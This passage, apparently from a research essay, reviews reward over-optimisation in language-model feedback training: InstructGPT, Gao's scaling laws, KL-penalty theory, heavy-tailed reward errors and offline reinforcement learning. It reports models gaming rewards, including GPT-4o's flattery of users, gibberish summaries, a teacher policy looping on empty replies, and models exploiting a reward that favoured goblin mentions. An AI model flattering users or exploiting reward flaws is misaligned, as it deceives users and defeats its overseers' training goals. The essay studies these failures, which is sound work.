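In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to the Reddit posts and used feedback to train models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. They collected labels in large batches and spent much more time instructing the labellers, who agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The results were much better. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to those written by the posts' authors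 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

The researchers then studied over-optimisation by training several policies against one fixed reward model, weakening the KL penalty to allow more optimisation, and asking labellers to judge the output. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model gave higher scores to the summaries they liked less.

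Stiennon and colleagues ended up using policies with KL divergences of 14 and 18. A policy with a KL divergence of 250 wrote about a broken fridge: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Its other summaries had nearly the same wording, and several ended with "pls halp". The researchers noted that the summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. Nobody would want these summaries, but the failure was less complete than that of the Hero agent, which scored nothing for its exploit.

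The researchers also compared the learned reward with ROUGE, an older, hand-written measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they picked summaries by ROUGE score, people's approval peaked sooner and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. Although the learned reward was flawed, they could optimise for it further than for ROUGE before people's approval began to fall.

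### InstructGPT

Feedback training then expanded from one task to nearly anything a customer might ask for. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the models' outputs. They trained GPT-3 to imitate the examples, fitted a reward model with 6 billion parameters to the rankings, and then trained GPT-3 further to raise its score from the reward model. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

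Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of what to do. Some of the improvement came from imitating the contractors, but the feedback training also helped, since InstructGPT beat a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate them about 73% of the time.

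The reward model stayed fixed during each training run, which is the important detail for the Atari lesson. Ouyang and colleagues could collect new rankings between runs, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The reward model wasn't especially accurate either. In a test of the method, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from about 72% of the time and those of other labellers about 70%. Much of the error is probably disagreement between people, since the labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

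InstructGPT improved even though it was trained on a frozen and fairly inaccurate reward. The researchers added a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not simply learned to please one group of contractors. But people recruited in the same way would probably miss some of the same mistakes, so their agreement can't rule out errors that most raters would overlook. InstructGPT still made up facts, went along with false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

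### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the curve that Stiennon and colleagues found is expensive because every point needs new human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing the people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treating its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers fitted smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then trained a policy against a frozen proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Christiano and Ibarz had used synthetic labels in much the same way, with the game score as the gold standard.

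To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the square root of the KL divergence from its starting point:

d = √KL

Under reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where log is the natural logarithm and α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly speaking, α says how much true quality the policy gains as it moves, and β says how quickly the reward model's errors eat into that gain. When d is small, the α term dominates and the gold score rises. As d grows, so does β log d, and once it exceeds α the policy is worse than when it started.

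Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.3. These values are illustrative, not taken from the experiments.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 10.3 in the example. The gain falls back to zero at d = e^(α/β), or about 28, which is e ≈ 2.7 times the peak distance whatever the constants are. At d = 5, less than halfway to the peak, the policy already has more than 80% of the possible gain, so a developer who is unsure where the peak lies loses little by stopping too soon.

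(The formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep slope.)

The researchers fitted a second formula, d(α − βd), to best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

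Larger reward models were safer to optimise against. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same as the reward model grew, while β fell. In the example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from 10.3 to about 20 and raise its height from 3.1 to 5.0. More data also helped, but reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not over-optimise more, though they tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. In contrast, among the traffic agents that Pan and colleagues trained, larger networks behaved worse.

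### Does a KL penalty improve the trade-off?

Most of these experiments used no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, at any given KL divergence the policy reached a higher proxy score but not a higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, and stopping training early would have had the same effect on the gold score. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

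If this holds generally, a KL penalty keeps a policy from moving too far from the original model but doesn't help it find better answers along the way. Ziegler's model wrote gibberish when trained without a penalty, which is consistent with this because nobody had stopped that run early.

Developers can also use the formula to estimate the value of online feedback. They could split a distance d into k equal stages and fit a fresh reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, this raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. In the example, covering the distance of 10.3 in four stages would add 0.3 × 10.3 × log 4 ≈ 4.3 to the original 3.1. Such a large improvement would agree with what the Atari researchers saw when they kept collecting labels. But Gao and colleagues did not test this, and the calculation must fail at some point, because it implies that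 developers could keep improving a model just by dividing the same distance into ever smaller steps.

The study's main weakness is the gold model. The experiment can show a policy finding differences between the proxy and the gold model, but it can't show the mistakes that people make, such as approving of a robot hand that only seems to grasp a ball. Real over-optimisation could therefore be worse than these curves suggest.

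### Newer measurements

Other researchers have since found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fitted *direct alignment* methods well, even though these methods train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

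Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the amount of data limits the gain, and concluded that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K is larger than about log M, moving further from the starting point brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √log M by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on data fitted the results closely, although Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an existing model and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

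New feedback still helps, but perhaps only briefly. In one experiment in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a stronger "expert" model stood in for people, and a proxy learned to predict its scores. Each update repaired the proxy, but in every round the policy over-optimised against it within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted over-optimisation considerably better. Wang and colleagues likewise report that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

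A popular recent alternative is to have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked a model trained this way on medical questions. Its score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its training score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the gap between the two had grown from 29 points to 44, so the test score had fallen by about 3 points. On science questions, the test score fell by 22 points.

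A flawed reward does not always produce a peak and a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the kinds of answers that training will find.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of feedback training in a product came in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

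OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but had combined badly. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new signals weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said more simply that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

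The warning signs before release were weak. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

The sycophancy in OpenAI's model resembles the copied summaries more than the problems with frozen rewards in Atari. The reward was recent and came from real people, but it was wrong because those people approved of the behaviour, so more of the same feedback would not have helped. OpenAI did not publish a curve like Gao's, so we can't tell whether the model became sycophantic because training went on too long or because the combined reward was higher for flattery from the beginning.

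This was not confined to one update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which AI systems giving personal advice endorsed users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Laban and colleagues found that asking "are you sure?" made models change their answer 46% of the time on average, across ten models and seven classification tasks. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which cites that figure, also warns that measurements of sycophancy depend heavily on how researchers word the test, and that the automated judges they use often haven't been checked against people's impressions.

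It is unclear how much sycophancy comes from feedback training. Early work by Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues traced sycophancy to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which ran three sycophancy benchmarks at different stages of training, disputes this in its title. Sycophancy in trained models is therefore good evidence that feedback training does not remove the fault, but weaker evidence that reward models cause it.

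### Goblins

A less serious case looks more like what happened in Atari. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often. Uses of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. Two-thirds of those uses came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that accounted for only 2.5% of responses. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports that OpenAI found the cause by comparing training outputs with and without the creatures. One reward signal scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than otherwise similar answers that didn't.

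Nobody had wanted goblins, so the error in the reward was accidental, like the one in Hero. The habit also spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the faulty signal. *Where the goblins came from* explains that GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone at OpenAI found the cause, and its testers soon noticed the goblins too. The models evidently exploited a real loophole for months, but the result was mostly funny because they still answered people's questions.

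### How much of the Atari lesson carried over?

Researchers have found over-optimisation in language models of many sizes, with reward models, rubrics and direct alignment methods, usually by optimising further than a developer would want to. The warning about frozen rewards was right in that sense, and Gao's formula made it much more precise.

The collapse did not carry over to ordinary use. InstructGPT trained against a frozen reward model, and people strongly preferred the result. Even the withdrawn version of GPT-4o was a capable assistant with a bad habit. (Cheating on coding tests is a different matter, because the reward there comes from a program and not from people's judgments.)

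Part of this difference comes from how people ran the training. The Atari researchers let their agents keep training against frozen rewards to see what would happen, while OpenAI limited how far InstructGPT could move from its starting model and checked the results with human labellers. Stopping the Hero agent before its score collapsed would have made the frozen reward look better too. But caution can't explain the whole difference, because the policies in Gao's experiments improved at first without a KL penalty, and GPT-2 learned to write happy or descriptive text from labels that were all collected before training.

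## Why might pretraining have changed the result?

Nobody has settled why frozen rewards did so much less damage to language models than to Atari agents. The language models started out closer to what people wanted, their reward models had also learned from human text, the early tasks were single replies rather than long games, and developers may not have optimised very hard. Research on agents that learn only from recorded behaviour suggests another explanation, because these agents can do well even when the reward is wrong. Several of these explanations may be true at once, but they lead to different expectations about longer tasks and heavier training.

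### Starting near acceptable behaviour

An agent trained from scratch starts out no more likely to race than to drive in circles. A pretrained model asked for a summary already assigns most of its probability to text that looks like a summary, and almost none to rows of exclamation marks. Training has to overcome this difference before an exploit can become the model's usual output.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show how much the starting point matters when training includes a KL penalty. They treat a whole reply, x, as one choice. Call its probability π₀(x) under the original model and π(x) under the trained one, and its reward r(x). Training tries to maximise the average of

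r(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x))

over the replies that the trained model writes. To find the best policy, define a new set of probabilities

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes them add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(x) = β log(π*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z, and putting this into the first expression turns it into

β log Z − β log(π(x) / π*(x))

The policy has no effect on β log Z. The average of log(π(x) / π*(x)) is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is never below zero and reaches zero only when the two are identical. The best policy is therefore π* itself, so

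new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The pretrained model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and a smaller β gives the evidence more weight.

If an exploit scores 5 points more than ordinary behaviour, its odds relative to ordinary behaviour rise by a factor of exp(5 / 0.5) = e^10 ≈ 22,000 when β = 0.5, and by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, when β = 0.25.

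| Chance of the exploit before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 99.8% |

A rare exploit stays rare at the higher β but dominates at the lower one, so the protection depends on how hard developers optimise as well as on what the model learned in pretraining. With no penalty, the starting point no longer affects the best policy, which writes only the highest-scoring reply. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward were perfect.

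A KL penalty would have done little to help an Atari agent trained from scratch. The agent starts by pressing buttons at random, so penalizing it for moving away from that policy would have held back skilled play as much as any exploit.

Korbak and colleagues go further and credit the success of feedback training to the KL penalty rather than to reward maximisation. They argue that maximising reward without the penalty degrades text, while fitting the model to a target distribution, a related method that is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. This is a good argument for some kind of restraint, but Gao and colleagues found that an explicit penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the original model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) offers a way to reconcile the two findings, which is that a policy can also be kept near its starting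 point by stopping early or by using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the most common training algorithm, which limits each step.

The formula also describes only where training would end if it ran to completion. A policy learns from the replies it writes, and a reply with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not come up in 100,000 attempts. Training may never find an exploit that rare unless a series of more likely replies leads to it.

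### Silence at a low price

This protection relies on bad behaviour being rare in the original model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues argue that it may not be rare enough. A language model learns to predict what people write. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor assigns some probability to actions that no person would take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. It should be especially slow to rule out simple patterns, which reinforcement learning can then amplify.

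They prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy can get nearly the maximum reward while keeping its KL divergence from the predictor below a bound. That bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that describes the event and the reward, and it grows extremely slowly with more training data.

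Nobody can build the ideal predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher while the original model played the student. A separate network scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. The researchers capped the total KL divergence for each 256-token conversation at either 10 or 20.

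With the higher cap, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and its empty replies counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few exchanges, because once a transcript contains several empty replies, the original model also predicts more of them.

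A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the original model's teaching better than that of the policies with the higher KL cap 89% of the time.

Much of the problem came from the reward, which added up the scores of all the student's replies, so a conversation with many empty replies could score higher than one with a few cheerful ones. This resembles the boat race more than a flaw in human feedback. The researchers also ran only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little. Still, the experiment shows how a policy can accept a one-time loss to enter a repetitive pattern and then collect reward with almost no further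 loss. When conversations were longer but the total cap was unchanged, the share of empty replies stayed about the same under the lower cap and rose under the higher one.

### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail in another way if the reward model occasionally makes enormous mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The outcome depends on how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger. Their probability falls at least exponentially in a light-tailed distribution and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one.

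Suppose the original model's chance of writing a reply with an error above t points is either 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, or e^(−t), which is light-tailed. A new policy raises that chance to 1/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 1 to 1.5 points, whatever t is, but the KL cost differs greatly between the two cases.

| Size of error, t | New chance of a larger error | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
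|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, although their true quality is no better than that model's. These policies rely on rare, very large errors, and the rarer and larger the errors, the smaller the divergence can be. If the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality, without limit if quality has no ceiling.

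The theorem shows that the bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will lead to them. In the last row of the table, the original model's chance of producing the heavy-tailed error is one in a trillion, so a policy that learns from its own attempts would almost certainly never produce it. Kwa and colleagues also think training would more likely lead to other policies. Developers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap works badly when real outcomes are extreme. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

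The researchers examined two open reward models to see which kind of tail real reward models have. The scores appeared mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 1.9 points above an ordinary reply, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have required a KL divergence of about 13 for an average gain of roughly 0.02 points.

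Light-tailed errors that are unrelated to quality should not cause over-optimisation, yet Gao and colleagues measured plenty of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are related to quality, so that text that earns undeserved reward also tends to be worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why feedback training has worked.

The summarisers that Stiennon and colleagues trained support the same conclusion. Always choosing from a set of replies that the original model would give with probability p requires a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 13.8 when p is one in a million. Their policies had diverged by 14 and 18, and people liked the results. The policies had therefore moved far enough to adopt behaviour that the original model would show one time in a million, so something other than closeness to that model must have kept them from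 settling on an exploit.

### A reward model that starts with knowledge

Pretraining may have changed the result by improving the reward model. The Atari reward models had to learn from a few thousand comparisons both what was on the screen and which parts of it people cared about. Developers usually build a language reward model from a pretrained network, which already represents grammar, topics and many facts. The model then mainly has to learn from the comparisons which of these features people prefer, so it has a better chance of judging unfamiliar text sensibly.

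Two recent reward models fit this explanation. In *GRAM* (2025), reinforcement learning exploited ordinary reward models more than best-of-n sampling did. But when a policy trained against a reward model built for broad use, its score from a separate "oracle" kept rising along with the score the reward model predicted. *GRAM-R²* (2025) also reports less over-optimisation, and attributes it partly to pretraining on large amounts of unlabelled data and partly to having the model reason before it scores. How much each contributed is unclear. The oracle in *GRAM-R²* was another reward model, so the test would miss any mistakes the two models shared.

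Pretraining gives reward models biases as well as knowledge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love", while models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". The difference remained when one developer trained both kinds of model on the same preference data.

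The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. The gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data, but closing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than the 60,000 labels Ziegler and colleagues used for each summarisation task. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the others at that point. Another pair, which other researchers had trained by a different method, still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

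The preference for love over freedom suggests that a reward model can keep errors from pretraining that its labellers never taught it, though the preference itself is hardly reward hacking. Several reward models might share such errors. Averaging several models worked in McKinney and colleagues' two-room experiment, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all the models in a group may make consistent errors on unfamiliar replies, and averaging would leave those errors in place.

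Optimising the policy harder may still lead it to replies unlike the ones people labelled, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. Better judgment from the evaluator only postpones this problem, and Wang and colleagues caution that an evaluator that reasons better is not necessarily harder to over-optimise.

In simulations for *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), retraining the reward model reduced over-optimisation from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was the most robust approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised. These results support both explanations, since a better reward model helped and so did going back to a good starting point.

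### One reply, one score

Many of the exploits in games were loops, like the boat's circling and the Hero agent's repeated misses. Early feedback training gave language models little chance to loop, because the model wrote one reply, received one score and moved on to another prompt. Korbak and colleagues note that the problem then has no real state, meaning that the model's earlier actions don't change the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning becomes a search for the best-scoring reply.

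Single replies also simplify the reward model's task. In Atari, it had to infer which moment in a clip to reward, and Ibarz and colleagues linked the exploits to errors in those inferences. A language reward model scores a whole reply, the same unit the labellers compared.

The single-reply format rules out only some kinds of exploit. Over-optimisation is still common, as with GPT-2's exclamation marks, and a model can flatter someone in one reply.

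The silent-teacher experiment gives some idea of what happens when a policy is rewarded after every exchange rather than once at the end. The policy found a loop despite its pretraining and a strict limit on KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues did not run a version with a single exchange for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show how much the repeated rewards mattered.

### A small amount of reinforcement learning

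Feedback training may also have gone well because there was so little of it. Evan Hubinger, who led the 2019 work on learned objectives, takes this view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning brings out a persona that the pretrained model can already imitate, and that current models are still largely at this stage. Enough training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods could instead create a coherent agent with its own goals. In early 2024 he put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and in 2025 he wrote that developers had not yet done much training of that kind.

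Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest why light training might work this way. A pretrained model can already simulate a knowledgeable, helpful person, and adapting that simulation is a simple way to earn a high reward, so training is likely to do that before building anything new. They contrast this with networks that learned chess and Go from random weights, which had no personas to adapt.

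Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether later training adds new abilities. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities from scratch. Marks and colleagues add that training after pretraining grew substantially during 2025 without making personas a noticeably worse guide to how assistants behave, though this is their impression rather than a measurement. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same work, still raises the worry that longer and more intensive training will make models less like personas.

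A small amount of training cannot be the whole explanation. An Atari agent that stops training after a few thousand steps doesn't exploit its reward, but it can't play the game either. A small amount of training can produce a useful assistant only if pretraining has already provided most of the necessary ability.

### Learning from recorded behaviour

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. This differs from frozen feedback, where the judgments are fixed but the policy keeps producing new behaviour. InstructGPT, for example, generated new replies throughout training.

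Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline agents, which learn from recorded data, could perform surprisingly well when trained with wrong rewards. They replaced the true reward with zeros, random numbers or its own negative, and trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms on various simulated robot tasks. One task was to make a one-legged robot hop forward as fast as possible without falling. On some datasets, agents trained with a wrong reward did this better than agents trained with the true one.

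Li and colleagues trace this to two things combined. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they treat actions with unknown consequences as bad, so the agent stays in situations that the recordings cover. The recordings also happen to favour good behaviour. A recording of the hopping robot stops when it falls, so an agent can remain in familiar situations for long only by staying upright, which is most of what the designers wanted in this task. The researchers call the tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct.

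The effect mostly disappears without helpful recordings. For example, recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot, all last 1,000 steps however well it runs, and agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. Varied recordings also gave less protection against wrong rewards, because an agent could stay within the data in many ways, some of them bad.

A language model's KL penalty resembles pessimism because it discourages text that the original model would be unlikely to write. But the analogy is weak in two ways. First, pretraining text is extremely varied and includes a lot of bad behaviour, so if the robot results carry over, staying close to that text should offer only limited protection. Second, most feedback training lets the policy write new text instead of learning only from fixed data. Direct alignment methods can train on a fixed set of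 comparisons, but they over-optimise too.

The survival instinct also does little to produce new behaviour. An agent that avoids whatever the recordings don't cover has no reason to try a move that nobody has played, and Leike hoped that learned rewards would lead to such moves. The hopping robot stayed up for longer than the agents that produced its recordings, but this was a modest extension of the recorded behaviour. Developers who want a system to discover new behaviour will have to let it try actions that the data doesn't cover, which also allows it to find exploits.

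### Longer tasks and heavier training

A good starting point gives less protection on longer tasks because the policy can collect more rewards to offset the penalty for moving away from it. With β = 0.5, switching to a repetitive pattern that adds 10 to the KL divergence lowers the objective by 5 points once. If the pattern then gains 0.1 points at every step, it makes up that loss after 50 steps, which a short reply may not reach but a task with thousands of steps will.

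The table compares what each explanation would lead us to expect if it were the main one.

| Main reason for the early success | Longer tasks | Heavier training |
|---|---|---|
| The policy starts near acceptable behaviour | Exploits with a one-off cost become worthwhile | Exploits that were rare at the start become common |
| The reward model is pretrained | More errors where outcomes are hard to judge from text | Trouble comes later with better reward models, but still comes |
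| Each reply gets one score | Loops return, even with light training | Single replies may get worse, but without the loops seen in games |
| There was little optimisation | Little change unless the tasks also need more training | Exploits return, even in short tasks |
| Fixed data restrains the policy | Little change while the policy stays within the data | Little change without exploration, and exploits once the policy explores |

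Most of these explanations predict more trouble from heavier training, so finding more exploits in a heavily trained model would not help us choose between them. Training models heavily on short tasks and lightly on long ones would be more informative. If developers lengthen the tasks and add training at the same time, we won't be able to tell which change mattered.

Researchers would need to test the role of pretraining by varying only what the policy or the reward model knows at the start, while keeping the task, the reward and the amount of training the same. If single replies or light training are enough to explain the early success, this initial knowledge should make little difference to how often a policy exploits its reward.

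## What do experiments that vary prior knowledge show?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on feedback training that varies only prior knowledge. The nearest substitutes come from people playing scrambled video games, agents playing the board game Diplomacy, a game agent trained in the same stages as a language model, and language models on the 2017 gridworlds. In each of them, something besides prior knowledge changes, so we have to work out how much of the result prior knowledge explains.

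### People without their usual clues

When Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple platform game with meaningless textures, people slowed down but an agent trained from scratch did not. They then used a larger game to find out which knowledge people had been relying on. The player has to take a key to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy, without being told any of this beforehand. A different group of 120 people played each version of this larger game.

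| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects became plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Objects got misleading pictures | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the empty space, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Decoy blocks hid where the objects were | 7.7 minutes |
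| All these clues were missing | 20 minutes |

In the original version, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 people did. People could infer from the original pictures what the game would reward before they had received any reward. An agent trained from scratch lacks that information. People took longer when the pictures were misleading, with coins and ice creams in place of the enemy and the spikes, than when everything was a plain block.

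The agent played smaller versions of the game because the full one was too hard for it. Most of the changes made no significant difference, but the agent needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the screen and so treats similar patterns similarly. Even an agent with random weights therefore starts with a built-in assumption, although this gives it no information about what the designers want.

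Prior knowledge also made people play worse in some ways. In another small game, a robot could walk to a princess, and the researchers had hidden rewards in the empty space around them. Thirty people assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. Someone who thinks they know what a game is about is unlikely to find a loophole in its scoring, but is also unlikely to find an unexpected good strategy.

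These experiments mainly measured how quickly people and agents learn. The larger game rewarded only finishing, so there was nothing to exploit. People also differ from small neural networks in many ways besides what they know about keys.

### Human conventions in Diplomacy

The Diplomacy experiments compare networks with other networks. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game about conquering Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a province, and players can support each other's units, but the two orders have to match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they can signal their intentions only through their moves.

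In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, starting from random weights and using no human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a correction for luck.

Seven equally good players would average one seventh of the points each, or 14.3%. A single DORA scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games, but a single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA was evidently good at a style of play that worked among its own copies. That style didn't work well even with a second DORA trained from a different random seed, and one scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other.

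Two players can beat two opponents just as they can beat one, if each knows what their partner will do. Many conventions would work, and self-play settles on one more or less by accident. An agent can't learn from the score which conventions people use, just as it can't learn from the points in the boat race whether people want laps.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, added that information. They trained a network, the anchor, to imitate human games. They then trained a new agent, Diplodocus, by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the anchor. They tested DORA and two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that one player was a machine but not which one. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 27% and 26% and ranked first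 and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA scored 13% and ranked 32nd.

Three experts later reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. One thought that DORA didn't account for vindictiveness. When playing Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack.

A third agent, DNVI, began with networks trained on human games, but nothing kept it close to them during self-play. In games among a varied set of agents, DNVI scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DNVI also got worse at predicting human moves as it trained. A variant that kept using the original human-trained network to propose moves during self-play scored 20%. Starting from human games therefore helped little by itself, but helped considerably more when something in training preserved that starting point.

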